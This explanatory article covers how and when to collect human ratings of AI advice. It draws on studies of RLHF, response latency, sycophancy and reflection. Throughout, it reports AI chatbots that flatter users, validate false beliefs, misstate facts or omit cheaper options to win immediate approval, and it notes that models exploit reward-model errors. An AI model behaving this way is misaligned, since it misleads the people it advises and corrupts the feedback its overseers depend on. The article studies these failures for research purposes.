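# Collecting human ratings of AI advice: first, delayed and comparative judgments

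## What a rating of AI advice is for, and the choices in collecting one

A rating of AI advice is a person's judgment of something an AI system recommended or explained to them, such as a score from 1 to 5, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers. Developers use these ratings to decide which of two models is better and to train new ones. They mostly ask for ratings straight away, but people often judge the same advice differently after thinking it over, checking it or acting on it. Anyone who collects ratings therefore has to decide when to ask, what the rater should know by then, and what form the rating should take.

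*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a shopping example. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the shop's records do not specify its resolution. The customer cannot see the records, so she asks the shop's chatbot, which recommends Option B as the most affordable set with 8K. Suppose she rates the chatbot 5 out of 5, buys the television, and finds at home that it is not 8K. Her rating was sincere, but it was a poor measure of how well the advice served her.

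A language model played the customer in that dialogue, but Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Participants received a similar requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. One group used a chatbot whose training had rewarded immediate approval, and rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. After the researchers told the buyers whether the product met the requirement, the group's average fell to 2.65. The 3.74 is an average of first ratings, which people give during or right after reading the advice, before they have checked it or acted on it. A later rating is any judgment of the same advice after a delay. The 2.65 comes from outcome-informed ratings, which are later ratings given by people who have seen the result.

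### How developers use ratings

The simpler use of ratings is to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a candidate model to a small number of ChatGPT users before release and looks at their thumbs up and down, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. LMArena, also called Arena, compares models in public. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models using these votes. LMArena says the votes have changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

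The other use is training models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human judgments scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that records of people's preferences serve as a proxy for what people want from an answer, because nobody can write that down as a function for a computer to optimise.

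In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure that many later projects follow. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which they had already tuned on example answers that contractors wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then took three steps.

1. Collect judgments. About 40 contractors looked at between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons (choices of the better of two), and a ranking of nine contains 36.
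2. Fit a reward model, the learned predictor of human judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that the contractors would probably prefer.
3. Optimise against it. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model under strong pressure to raise its score will exploit the predictor's mistakes.

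No person judges anything in the third step, so the signal that shapes the final model lacks whatever the contractors did not know when they ranked the responses. If raters approve of a confident claim about 8K because they cannot check it, the reward model learns to score such claims highly, and training produces more of them.

Turning choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which gives each item a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater prefers item A to item B as

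P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. With no gap it would be 50 in 100, and with a gap of 3 about 95. Fitting estimates the scores from recorded choices. For each comparison, the procedure computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice. In the example, this is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The procedure then adjusts the scores to reduce the average of these values.

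A reward model uses this formula with scores from a neural network, so it can score responses that no rater has seen. Arena's *FAQ* describes the same statistics applied to whole models. In both cases only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, and two bad answers can have the same gap as two good ones. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

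The formula also has no term for when the rater was asked or what they knew. If someone prefers A on Monday, finds an error in it, and prefers B on Friday, the two ratings contradict each other, and the contradiction counts as chance in the fit.

That omission mattered less in the setting where the modern method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found them easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and they allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random. A quick judgment is reasonable there because a viewer can see in the clip whether the robot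 did a backflip. The merit of a recommendation to buy a television, however, depends mostly on things outside its text. Quick ratings are still attractive because they speed up data collection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes this step as a critical bottleneck of RLHF, and delayed questions slow it further.

In April 2025 OpenAI used quick ratings both to train and to test an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and both uses failed. The update added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the training signals. Small-scale tests then seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response and released it. Within days the company was withdrawing the update for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the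 user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened the main training signal, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier company statement, which admitted more bluntly that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Whichever account is right, if flattery raises immediate approval, a test that measures immediate approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

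### What the rating is supposed to measure

People who collect ratings do not always settle what they want to know. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, as "this is what we really care about". They had also asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the output. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they could like an answer that missed what the user wanted.

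These difficulties arise because a developer may want to measure any of three things. The first is how satisfied the person is now. She is the authority on that, and a first rating measures it about as directly as anything can. The second is the judgment she would reach on consideration, with time and the relevant facts. This is still her own opinion, but she may never form it, and a later rating can only approximate it. The third is whether the advice benefits her. Her opinion is evidence about that, but it can be wrong.

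Measuring benefit takes a yardstick that does not depend on the rating. True utility, in the sense used here, is how well the decision that a person makes on the advice serves her stated needs. Liang and colleagues could calculate it because they had assigned the needs themselves:

- a purchase that fails the requirement counts −1;
- no purchase counts 0;
- a purchase that meets the requirement counts the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

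Our television buyer would get 1 for Option C, 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77 for Option A, and −1 for a set without 8K. The measure is crude because it considers only one required feature and the price. Outside an experiment, researchers also don't have a complete list of a person's needs. But the score doesn't depend on how charming the chatbot was.

The ranking of two advisers depends on which of the three measurements the developer uses. The experiment compared the chatbot that learned from immediate judgments with another that learned from judgments given after a simulated outcome. First ratings averaged 3.74 for the former and 3.69 for the latter. After the outcome, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71, and true utility was −0.16 and 0.43. The first-rating gap of 0.05 is too small to count as a preference, because its standard error is about 0.14, given roughly 100 people per chatbot and the reported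 spread of scores. People could not tell the two chatbots apart at first, although the one that learned from immediate judgments was leading its users into purchases that were worse on average than buying nothing.

A rating after the outcome can miss the benefit too. In another of the researchers' dialogues, a simulated customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them at $950 and Option B at $770. The chatbot, this time one trained on judgments after the outcome, says Option A is the only suitable machine. The customer buys it, and the racks adjust. She has no reason to complain, because she never finds out about Option B. Her true utility is 770/950, or 0.81, and honest advice would have brought it to 1. A shopper who learns only whether her own machine has the racks could rate the chatbot's advice and the honest advice equally, though the honest advice would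 have saved her $180. Liang and colleagues present the case as a failure of their own method, which showed evaluators the result for the chosen item but not for the others.

Which of the three targets is right depends on the request. Immediate satisfaction may be all that matters for a bedtime story. For a purchase or a medical or legal question, it is at best a proxy, and a developer who uses it should give some evidence that it tracks what it stands in for.

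### What can come between the first rating and a later one

A later rating differs from a first one because something happened in between, which the word "delay" describes poorly. The person may have thought more about the advice without learning any new facts, in which case her new judgment is a reflective rating. She may have learned something new by checking a claim or hearing from a colleague. She may have acted on the advice and experienced the result. Or she may have kept using the same adviser for weeks, which is repeated exposure, and formed a view of its habits that affects how she judges each answer.

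All of these turn up in one small study. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension asked for ratings after conversations with a chatbot and asked again when a related email appeared. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of them with both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. In interviews the participants gave quite different reasons for changing their minds:

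- One had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, until a colleague told her that the policy no longer existed.
- Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to get through it, and found that it made less food than she expected. (This conversation was not among the rated ones.)
- The same participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how affirming the chatbot tended to be, and she grew warier of its praise.
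- A fourth reason looks at first like pure reflection. A participant put his revised rating down to having had "more time to sit with it". His browsing record shows that he had meanwhile consulted several research papers.

The last case is hard to interpret because the rater credits further thought, while the record points at least partly to new information. The follow-up screen also showed people their original conversation and a summary of their browsing, which alone may have prompted them to reconsider. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the fact that an outcome was predictable.

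The shopping experiment, at the other extreme, had hardly any delay, with participants finishing the whole session in a median of 4 minutes 54 seconds. Only one fact changed, whether the product met the requirement, and the design makes it possible to attribute most of the fall in ratings to that fact. The experiment cannot show the effect of an extra day of thought or a month with the same chatbot. Evidence for one of these causes does not apply to the others. A study of reflection has to keep the facts fixed, and a study of new information has to control which facts participants receive. A study of outcomes needs people who have acted, or who at least know what followed from the choice, and a study of repeated exposure has to follow the same users over time.

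### The choices in a rating procedure

The five-minute experiment and the two-week study show that when to ask the question and what the rater knows are separate decisions. Researchers also choose the form of the answer and what raters judge. An absolute rating scores one response by itself, while a pairwise comparison asks which of two is better, and the two forms can give conflicting results. Raters may judge a single reply or an adviser's conduct over a whole conversation or several weeks.

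| Choice | Main options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | On reading; after a set interval; after a decision or its result; at intervals over weeks | Cost, the number of people who still answer, and which causes of change can operate |
| What the rater knows by then | The advice alone; checked facts; the result of her own choice; the results of the alternatives as well | Whether she can detect a false claim or an omission |
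| Score or comparison | Absolute rating; pairwise comparison | Whether the data can show that both answers are poor, or only which is better |
| One response or a whole adviser | A single reply; a conversation; weeks of use | Whether the rating can guide the training of particular replies, and whether it can pick up habits such as flattery |

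## Taking the first rating: what it captures and what it misses

A reader can judge several things about a piece of advice as soon as she has read it. Suppose she has asked a chatbot what she overlooked in her notes on whether to accept a promotion or a job elsewhere. She can tell whether she understands the reply, whether it deals with her two options or with careers in general, and whether the tone grates. She can also catch mistakes on subjects she knows. But she can't tell whether the reply is right about the tax on a signing bonus without looking it up, and nobody knows yet whether she will like the new job. Omissions are even harder to judge, because a reader who doesn't know what a complete answer contains won't notice what is missing.

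Rating forms often ask about qualities that mix the two, such as whether an answer was useful. An answer about a job offer is useful if it leads to a better decision, so a rater who scores it immediately is predicting whether it will. She has to base that prediction on what she can observe, some of which has little to do with the advice.

### Waiting times and labels

A rater can observe how long an answer took to arrive. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, recruited 240 people online and gave each of them three short office tasks and a chatbot to help. Some people had to produce something new, such as a slogan or the missing middle of an article. Others had to give advice, for instance to a coworker who could not concentrate at home. Everyone used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the software held back the first word of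 each reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then showed the text at the same speed for all.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the chatbot's output as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20. The replies varied because participants wrote their own prompts, but the waits were assigned at random, so better text is unlikely to explain the higher ratings. The delay made little difference to how people worked, judging by the logs of their prompts, edits and copying. In their comments, participants often attributed the wait to the AI deliberating, but after long waits some became frustrated or doubted that the system was reliable.

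A longer wait doesn't always help. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research on web search, in which users tended to click on the page that loaded faster even when the content was identical. The effect of a delay probably depends on what people expect of the task. For anyone comparing two models, the awkward case is a slow model that beats a fast one on "thoughtfulness", because part of its lead may be due to the wait. The test should give both models the same delay, or at least record it. (Each participant in this experiment experienced only one delay, so the results don't show how people would judge a fast and a slow reply side by side.)

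Readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply can also change their ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 801 people an AI-written reply to someone in a personal dispute. They told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI system had. The text was the same under both labels, but people rated its quality about 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they believed a human had written it.

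### Agreement

Cheng and colleagues mainly asked how people respond to an adviser that takes their side. Researchers had mostly studied sycophancy as agreement with factual claims, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This is harder to check, because a researcher can't look up whether a user treated her sister fairly.

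On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, eleven AI models from seven developers sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply. For the first of these, the researchers took GPT-4o replies that sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the same style, using the forum's arguments and telling the poster that he or she was in the wrong, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one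 version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants rated the quality of the response, how much they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of an affirming response compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

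| Experiment | Rated quality of the response | Belief in having been in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. In the imagined disputes, these replies left them surer of a position that the forum had rejected. Participants in those disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an affirming one, a difference that a quality score doesn't measure.

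These results have three limitations. First, the experiments contrasted approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in quality ratings may reflect a dislike of being scolded rather than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues say that a neutral condition is hard to construct because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Second, nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The researchers had asked for conflicts resembling deliberately ambiguous examples, so the affirming chatbot may have been right about some of them. Third, participants reported their intentions at the end of a single session. The researchers didn't check later whether participants had apologised, or ask them to rate the advice again. The experiments also don't show whether people tire of an agreeable adviser after weeks of use.

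Even so, a developer who chose between these chatbots by average quality rating would have picked the affirming one every time. OpenAI made a similar choice with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, but the withdrawal could not remove the problem, which was older than the update. The affirming replies in the first experiment came from a version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024, about five months earlier, and other developers' models also sided with posters whom the forum had blamed. Cheng and colleagues suspect that optimising for immediate satisfaction helped to produce this tendency, though their experiments do not test that.

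### Thumbs up and down on Claude.ai

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked for the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ratings that users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, had volunteered by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to far more data than an outside group could collect.

They were looking for conversations that could leave a user worse placed to run her own life, and they distinguished three ways in which this might happen:

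- The chatbot could distort her beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- She could hand over a moral judgment, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- She could hand over a decision or action that depends on her values, for example by asking for the exact words of a breakup message.

The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether the harm occurred. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

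The main analysis covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

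For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher percentage of thumbs up than the sample as a whole, and the pattern held across topics.

The December conversations suggest why. When a chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by validating what she already thought, and rarely by inventing facts outright. Users mostly asked for this validation and built on it. People also asked for scripts for difficult messages, and often accepted the result with a word like "perfect". When someone gets the confirmation or script she asked for, her thumbs up accurately reflects that her request was met. At that moment she has no sign that anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues also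 allow for a less worrying reading, in which some people simply like to defer and their approval expresses a settled preference.

The researchers then looked for conversations in which the potential harm seemed to have occurred. The share of thumbs up was still above the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had apparently acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that was not really theirs. Some had sent a message that the chatbot had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me".

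This does not prove that people change their ratings once they have acted on bad advice, because Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions and judgments partly by expressions of regret in the conversation. They would probably not have counted someone who sent a scripted message that misrepresented her but never complained about it. Someone who complained was more likely both to be counted and to click thumbs down, so the low ratings partly result from the definition. The criteria for false beliefs may have raised ratings in a similar way, since the signs that a user had adopted one included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are presumably pleased.

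The timing of a thumbs rating is also unclear. A user who returns to report that a message backfired, and then clicks thumbs down, is rating the advice after seeing its outcome. Others may have had the same experience and never come back, leaving any earlier thumbs up in place. A developer who pools all the thumbs mixes judgments made before and after the outcome was known.

The whole comparison is also limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply to the same message, and because people choose whether to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A change in who leaves a rating can therefore look like a change in the chatbot. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues list several possible causes. One is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations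 made up a larger share of the rated ones.

They also tested whether this pattern of approval carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a judgment or decision, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The preference seen in raw thumbs ratings therefore does not necessarily carry over into a trained model, although this reward model did little to counteract it.

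### Why feeling helped is a poor check

The experiments on personal disputes suggest that replacing overall quality scores with questions about whether the advice helped people decide, or how confident they now feel, would increase the affirming chatbot's lead. Affirming replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by one to two points, considerably more than they raised the quality ratings. Confidence is informative only when someone knows independently which answer was right. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict was a rough substitute for that knowledge.

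Asking whether the adviser seemed fair doesn't solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the disapproving one. In the experiment with labels, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

Trust also fails as a check, because a low score doesn't show that the rater has discounted the advice. Cheng and colleagues report that people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much as one labelled as human. This matters for products that display a warning and then treat more sceptical ratings as a sign that the warning works.

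In the shopping experiment, first ratings were nearly the same for the better and the worse adviser, but in the personal disputes they were higher for the affirming reply. A developer can't correct first ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for flattery, because the size of the error depends on the subject and on what the rater can notice.

### What first ratings are good for

First ratings are also cheaper and easier to collect than later ones. Each live-chat participant in the study of personal disputes spent about 20 minutes and received $4, and the rating questions came at the end of a session that was needed anyway. To ask again a month later, the researchers would have had to find the same people, pay them again and accept that some would not answer.

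That loss of people can be large. In the two-week browser study, fewer than half of the conversations received both ratings. The people who answer a second time may also differ from those who don't, for instance because they want to report that something went wrong. A form shown to everyone at the end of a session can collect answers from nearly everyone who finishes, an advantage that voluntary thumbs ratings don't have.

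The rater also still has the text in front of her when she gives a first rating, so she can point to the paragraph that confused her or the sentence she found condescending. Three weeks later, she may remember only that the advice was fine, or she may be judging a mixture of that conversation and several others. A developer who wants to know which part of an answer to fix will usually get a more precise judgment from the first rating.

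Another reason to ask early is that a first rating comes before the outcome, which depends partly on luck. Suppose a chatbot recommends the train over the car because it is usually faster, and the train breaks down. The advice was sound given what anyone could know, but a passenger who was delayed for two hours may not rate it that way. Bad advice can turn out well by accident too. The outcome also depends on what the user does with the advice, and a good recipe can fail because the cook misread the oven.

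For the same reason, first ratings make experiments easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues could attribute the difference in perceived thoughtfulness to the delay because little else differed between the groups. After a month, other advice and events would have added noise and made a small effect harder to detect.

These advantages apply only to questions the rater can answer. She can say straight away whether the explanation was clear, and her view is good evidence, but she may only be guessing whether the tax advice was correct. Collecting thousands of such guesses cheaply won't fix that if the raters all make the same mistake.

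### What to ask at this point

It follows that a first-rating form should mostly ask about things the person can see, and should ask about them separately. A single score for "quality" lets a pleasant tone make up for a missing fact. These questions would do better:

- *Did the reply answer the question you asked?* Only the user knows what she meant, and an outside rater often has to guess.
- *Was any part hard to follow?* Let her mark the passage.
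- *How satisfied are you with the reply?* This is worth knowing, provided that the developer reports it as satisfaction and doesn't rename it accuracy or benefit.
- *Which of its claims did you already know or check?* If the form asks about accuracy at all, it should offer "I can't tell" as an answer. Otherwise people will guess, and their guesses will look like data.
- *What were you hoping for?* The options might include facts, a draft, a second opinion and reassurance. A high score from someone who wanted reassurance means something different from the same score given by someone who wanted her plan criticised.
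- *What do you intend to do now?* In the imagined disputes, the messages that people wrote revealed a large difference in how many would apologise.

It helps to ask people what they intend to do both before and after they read the advice. Cheng and colleagues did not need the earlier question because they compared groups, but a product team without a comparison group needs it to see whether the advice changed anything. The team should investigate any change, since the new plan may be better or worse than the old one.

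Some checks shouldn't depend on the user. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. A second reader can look for this without knowing who was right. Someone with the relevant expertise can check factual claims in a sample of highly rated answers. It makes sense to draw more of that sample from relationships and health, where the Claude.ai analysis found most of the risk, than from software.

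If an interface has room for only one question besides thumbs up or down, the best one is probably what the person intends to do. Answering takes a few seconds and records her plan before anything has gone right or wrong, so whoever contacts her later can ask whether she followed it.

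## Asking again after time to think

Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot about her promotion gives its reply 5 out of 5, reads it again the next morning, and lowers her score to 3. She has looked nothing up, but she has noticed that the reply never compares the two salaries. Her 3 is a reflective rating, and here it seems right to treat it as her real opinion, because the omission was already there when she gave the 5. But extra thought can also change a rating without improving it, and the result depends a good deal on how the researcher gets people to think.

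### Why researchers wanted considered judgments

*Approval-directed agents*, an early essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes a hypothetical person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to consider every action, because Arthur only has to predict what he would conclude if he did. Christiano offered this as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

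The words "at length" matter because an Arthur that aimed for Hugh's instant approval would have the same incentive to mislead as the television shop's chatbot. In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defined the value of an action as the extent to which the human operator would consider it good "upon reflection". He added that a formal definition would have to spell out what "upon reflection" means. Anyone designing a rating form faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since reflection might mean an hour of silent thought, a page of written reasons or a night's sleep. If these lead the same person to different verdicts, her considered judgment depends partly on which procedure the designer chose.

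Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gave a more everyday reason for wanting slow judgments. A video site that recommends lectures by clicks and likes relies mostly on quick impressions, and a lecture can seem useful at first glance while being full of errors. A student would rather have recommendations based on the opinion of someone who had checked the sources. But if checking one lecture takes five hours, it is impractical to collect millions of such opinions. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones.

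They also had AI safety in mind. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk on the project, Evans described an agent that, much like Arthur, takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgment. Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with Oxford researchers, linked the project to "distillation" on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. Distillation means training a fast system to predict the judgments people reach with more and more help.

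All of these researchers used "slow" to cover looking things up and talking to experts as well as thinking, so the lecture example is mainly an argument for checking facts. One of the two tasks in the 2018 study is relevant to the separate question of whether thinking alone improves a judgment.

### Fifteen seconds or four minutes

That task used Fermi estimation, or working out a rough quantity from things one already knows. For example, people judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg and whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They were not allowed to look up the quantities. In the second task, people judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They could use a search engine, so their later answers might reflect new information.

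Participants stated how likely each claim was to be true. They had 15 seconds to answer a Fermi question, then another 60 to revise the answer and another 180 to revise it again. For a political statement the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers measured accuracy by squared error. An answer of 80 per cent has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. An answer of 50 per cent has an error of 0.25 either way.

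More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments. They often answered 50 per cent at first, then moved towards 0 or 100 per cent as they had more time. People who were confident at the start were less likely to change their answers. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

The design may have narrowed the difference between first and slow answers. People could finish early, so some "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less. They were also revising an answer they had already entered, so someone who had stopped paying attention would look the same as someone who had thought again and reached the same answer.

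The similarity between fast and slow answers made the slow ones fairly easy to predict. In the hardest test, the researchers hid the slow answers for about 97 per cent of the training cases. For Fermi questions, the best algorithm's error (the squared gap between the predicted and actual slow answer) rose from 0.098 with all the training data to 0.112. Always predicting 50 per cent gave an error of 0.138. Fast answers were therefore a reasonable substitute for slow ones in this dataset. But developers most need to know when people will change their minds, and data in which fast and slow answers differ so little are a poor test of that. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and recommended tasks that need more thinking and research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly.

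One model was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its error on Fermi questions was 0.216, worse than always predicting 50 per cent. Many people were still unsure or wrong after four minutes of thought, so a slow judgment can't be assumed to be correct.

The team had planned a third task that was closer to rating advice, in which researchers would judge how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. That leaves the Fermi questions. They suggest a fairly modest conclusion about advice, which is that more time helps when the reader has something to work out. Thinking longer can help her estimate a whale's weight by comparing it with a lorry, but it can't help her find out whether a particular television has 8K.

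### Going back over the text

A time limit doesn't show how people use the time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 annotators, people paid to label data, read pairs of AI responses before choosing the more helpful one. The software blurred all the text, and annotators moved the mouse over it to reveal it. Three annotators judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

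In 54 per cent of trials, people went back to a part they had already left. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4 per cent of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4 per cent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 per cent finished on the response they chose, which looks more like a final check than a fresh comparison.

Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. A designer might conclude that a form should make people re-read but stop them from switching between responses.

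The data don't support that, because nobody told the annotators how to read. When one response answers the question and the other is off topic, most people will pick the one that answers it, perhaps glance back at it, and agree. When both responses are decent, people switch between them and end up divided. The closeness of the choice could explain both the reading pattern and the disagreement, and forcing people to read each response only once would not make a close choice easier. de Langis and colleagues did find that re-reading was unrelated to how similar the two responses were in meaning, but two responses can say different things and still be equally good. Careful people may also both re-read more and agree more.

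Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in responses they later rejected, so three of them could all agree because they had missed the same mistake in the last paragraph. The study also measured agreement between people, which doesn't show how often one person would give the same judgment twice (test-retest agreement).

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement by intuition. The workers then returned to each text, marked the passages that had affected them, and explained how their own background had shaped their view. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed a problem that, like the missing salary comparison, had been in the text from the start. The advertisement required native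 English speakers, which could exclude people who spoke the language perfectly.

Arzberger and colleagues give no count of such reversals, and they had no comparison group that only read the texts twice, so the benefit of the questions is unclear. The drawbacks are easier to see: the session took 32 minutes on average for two short texts, some people found it upsetting to recall discrimination, and others wrote only a word or two.

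### Scoring before or after explaining

Writing a review is another way to make people think, and a form can ask for it before or after the score. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. The researchers asked people to recall a recent restaurant meal that had either satisfied or dissatisfied them. Everyone scored the meal from 1 to 5 and wrote at least 30 words about it, in a randomly assigned order. The table shows the average scores in the first two experiments.

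| Meal recalled | Score first | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying, first experiment (109 people) | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| Dissatisfying, first experiment (110 people) | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| Satisfying, second experiment (111 people) | 4.76 | 4.31 |
| Dissatisfying, second experiment (121 people) | 1.69 | 2.01 |

People who scored first gave more extreme scores in both directions. In a third experiment, with 263 people, the effect was larger for meals eaten for enjoyment than for meals eaten to satisfy hunger. Wang and colleagues think people who score first rely more on feeling, and that writing a review makes people weigh the details. Questionnaire answers in the second experiment fitted this account, though participants gave them after both scoring and reviewing.

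Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.92 for scores that average 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is impossible. Even if everyone answered either 1 or 5, the standard deviation couldn't be above about 0.74. Their test statistic follows from the same figure, so a simple misprint is unlikely. The standard deviation reported for the average of 4.76 in the second experiment is possible, but only if almost everyone gave a 5 and a few people gave a 1 to a meal they were supposed to remember as satisfying. Until someone reanalyses the data or repeats the experiment, the direction of the effect is tentative and its size is unknown.

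Wang and colleagues also compared almost 7 million ratings from Yelp, where users score a business before writing about it, with about 800,000 from the film site Letterboxd, which asks for the review first. Yelp's scores cluster at 1 and 5, while Letterboxd's are more concentrated in between. The order of the questions may not explain this difference, because the sites have different users and Yelp mostly covers local businesses. An angry customer has more reason to review a plumber than a film.

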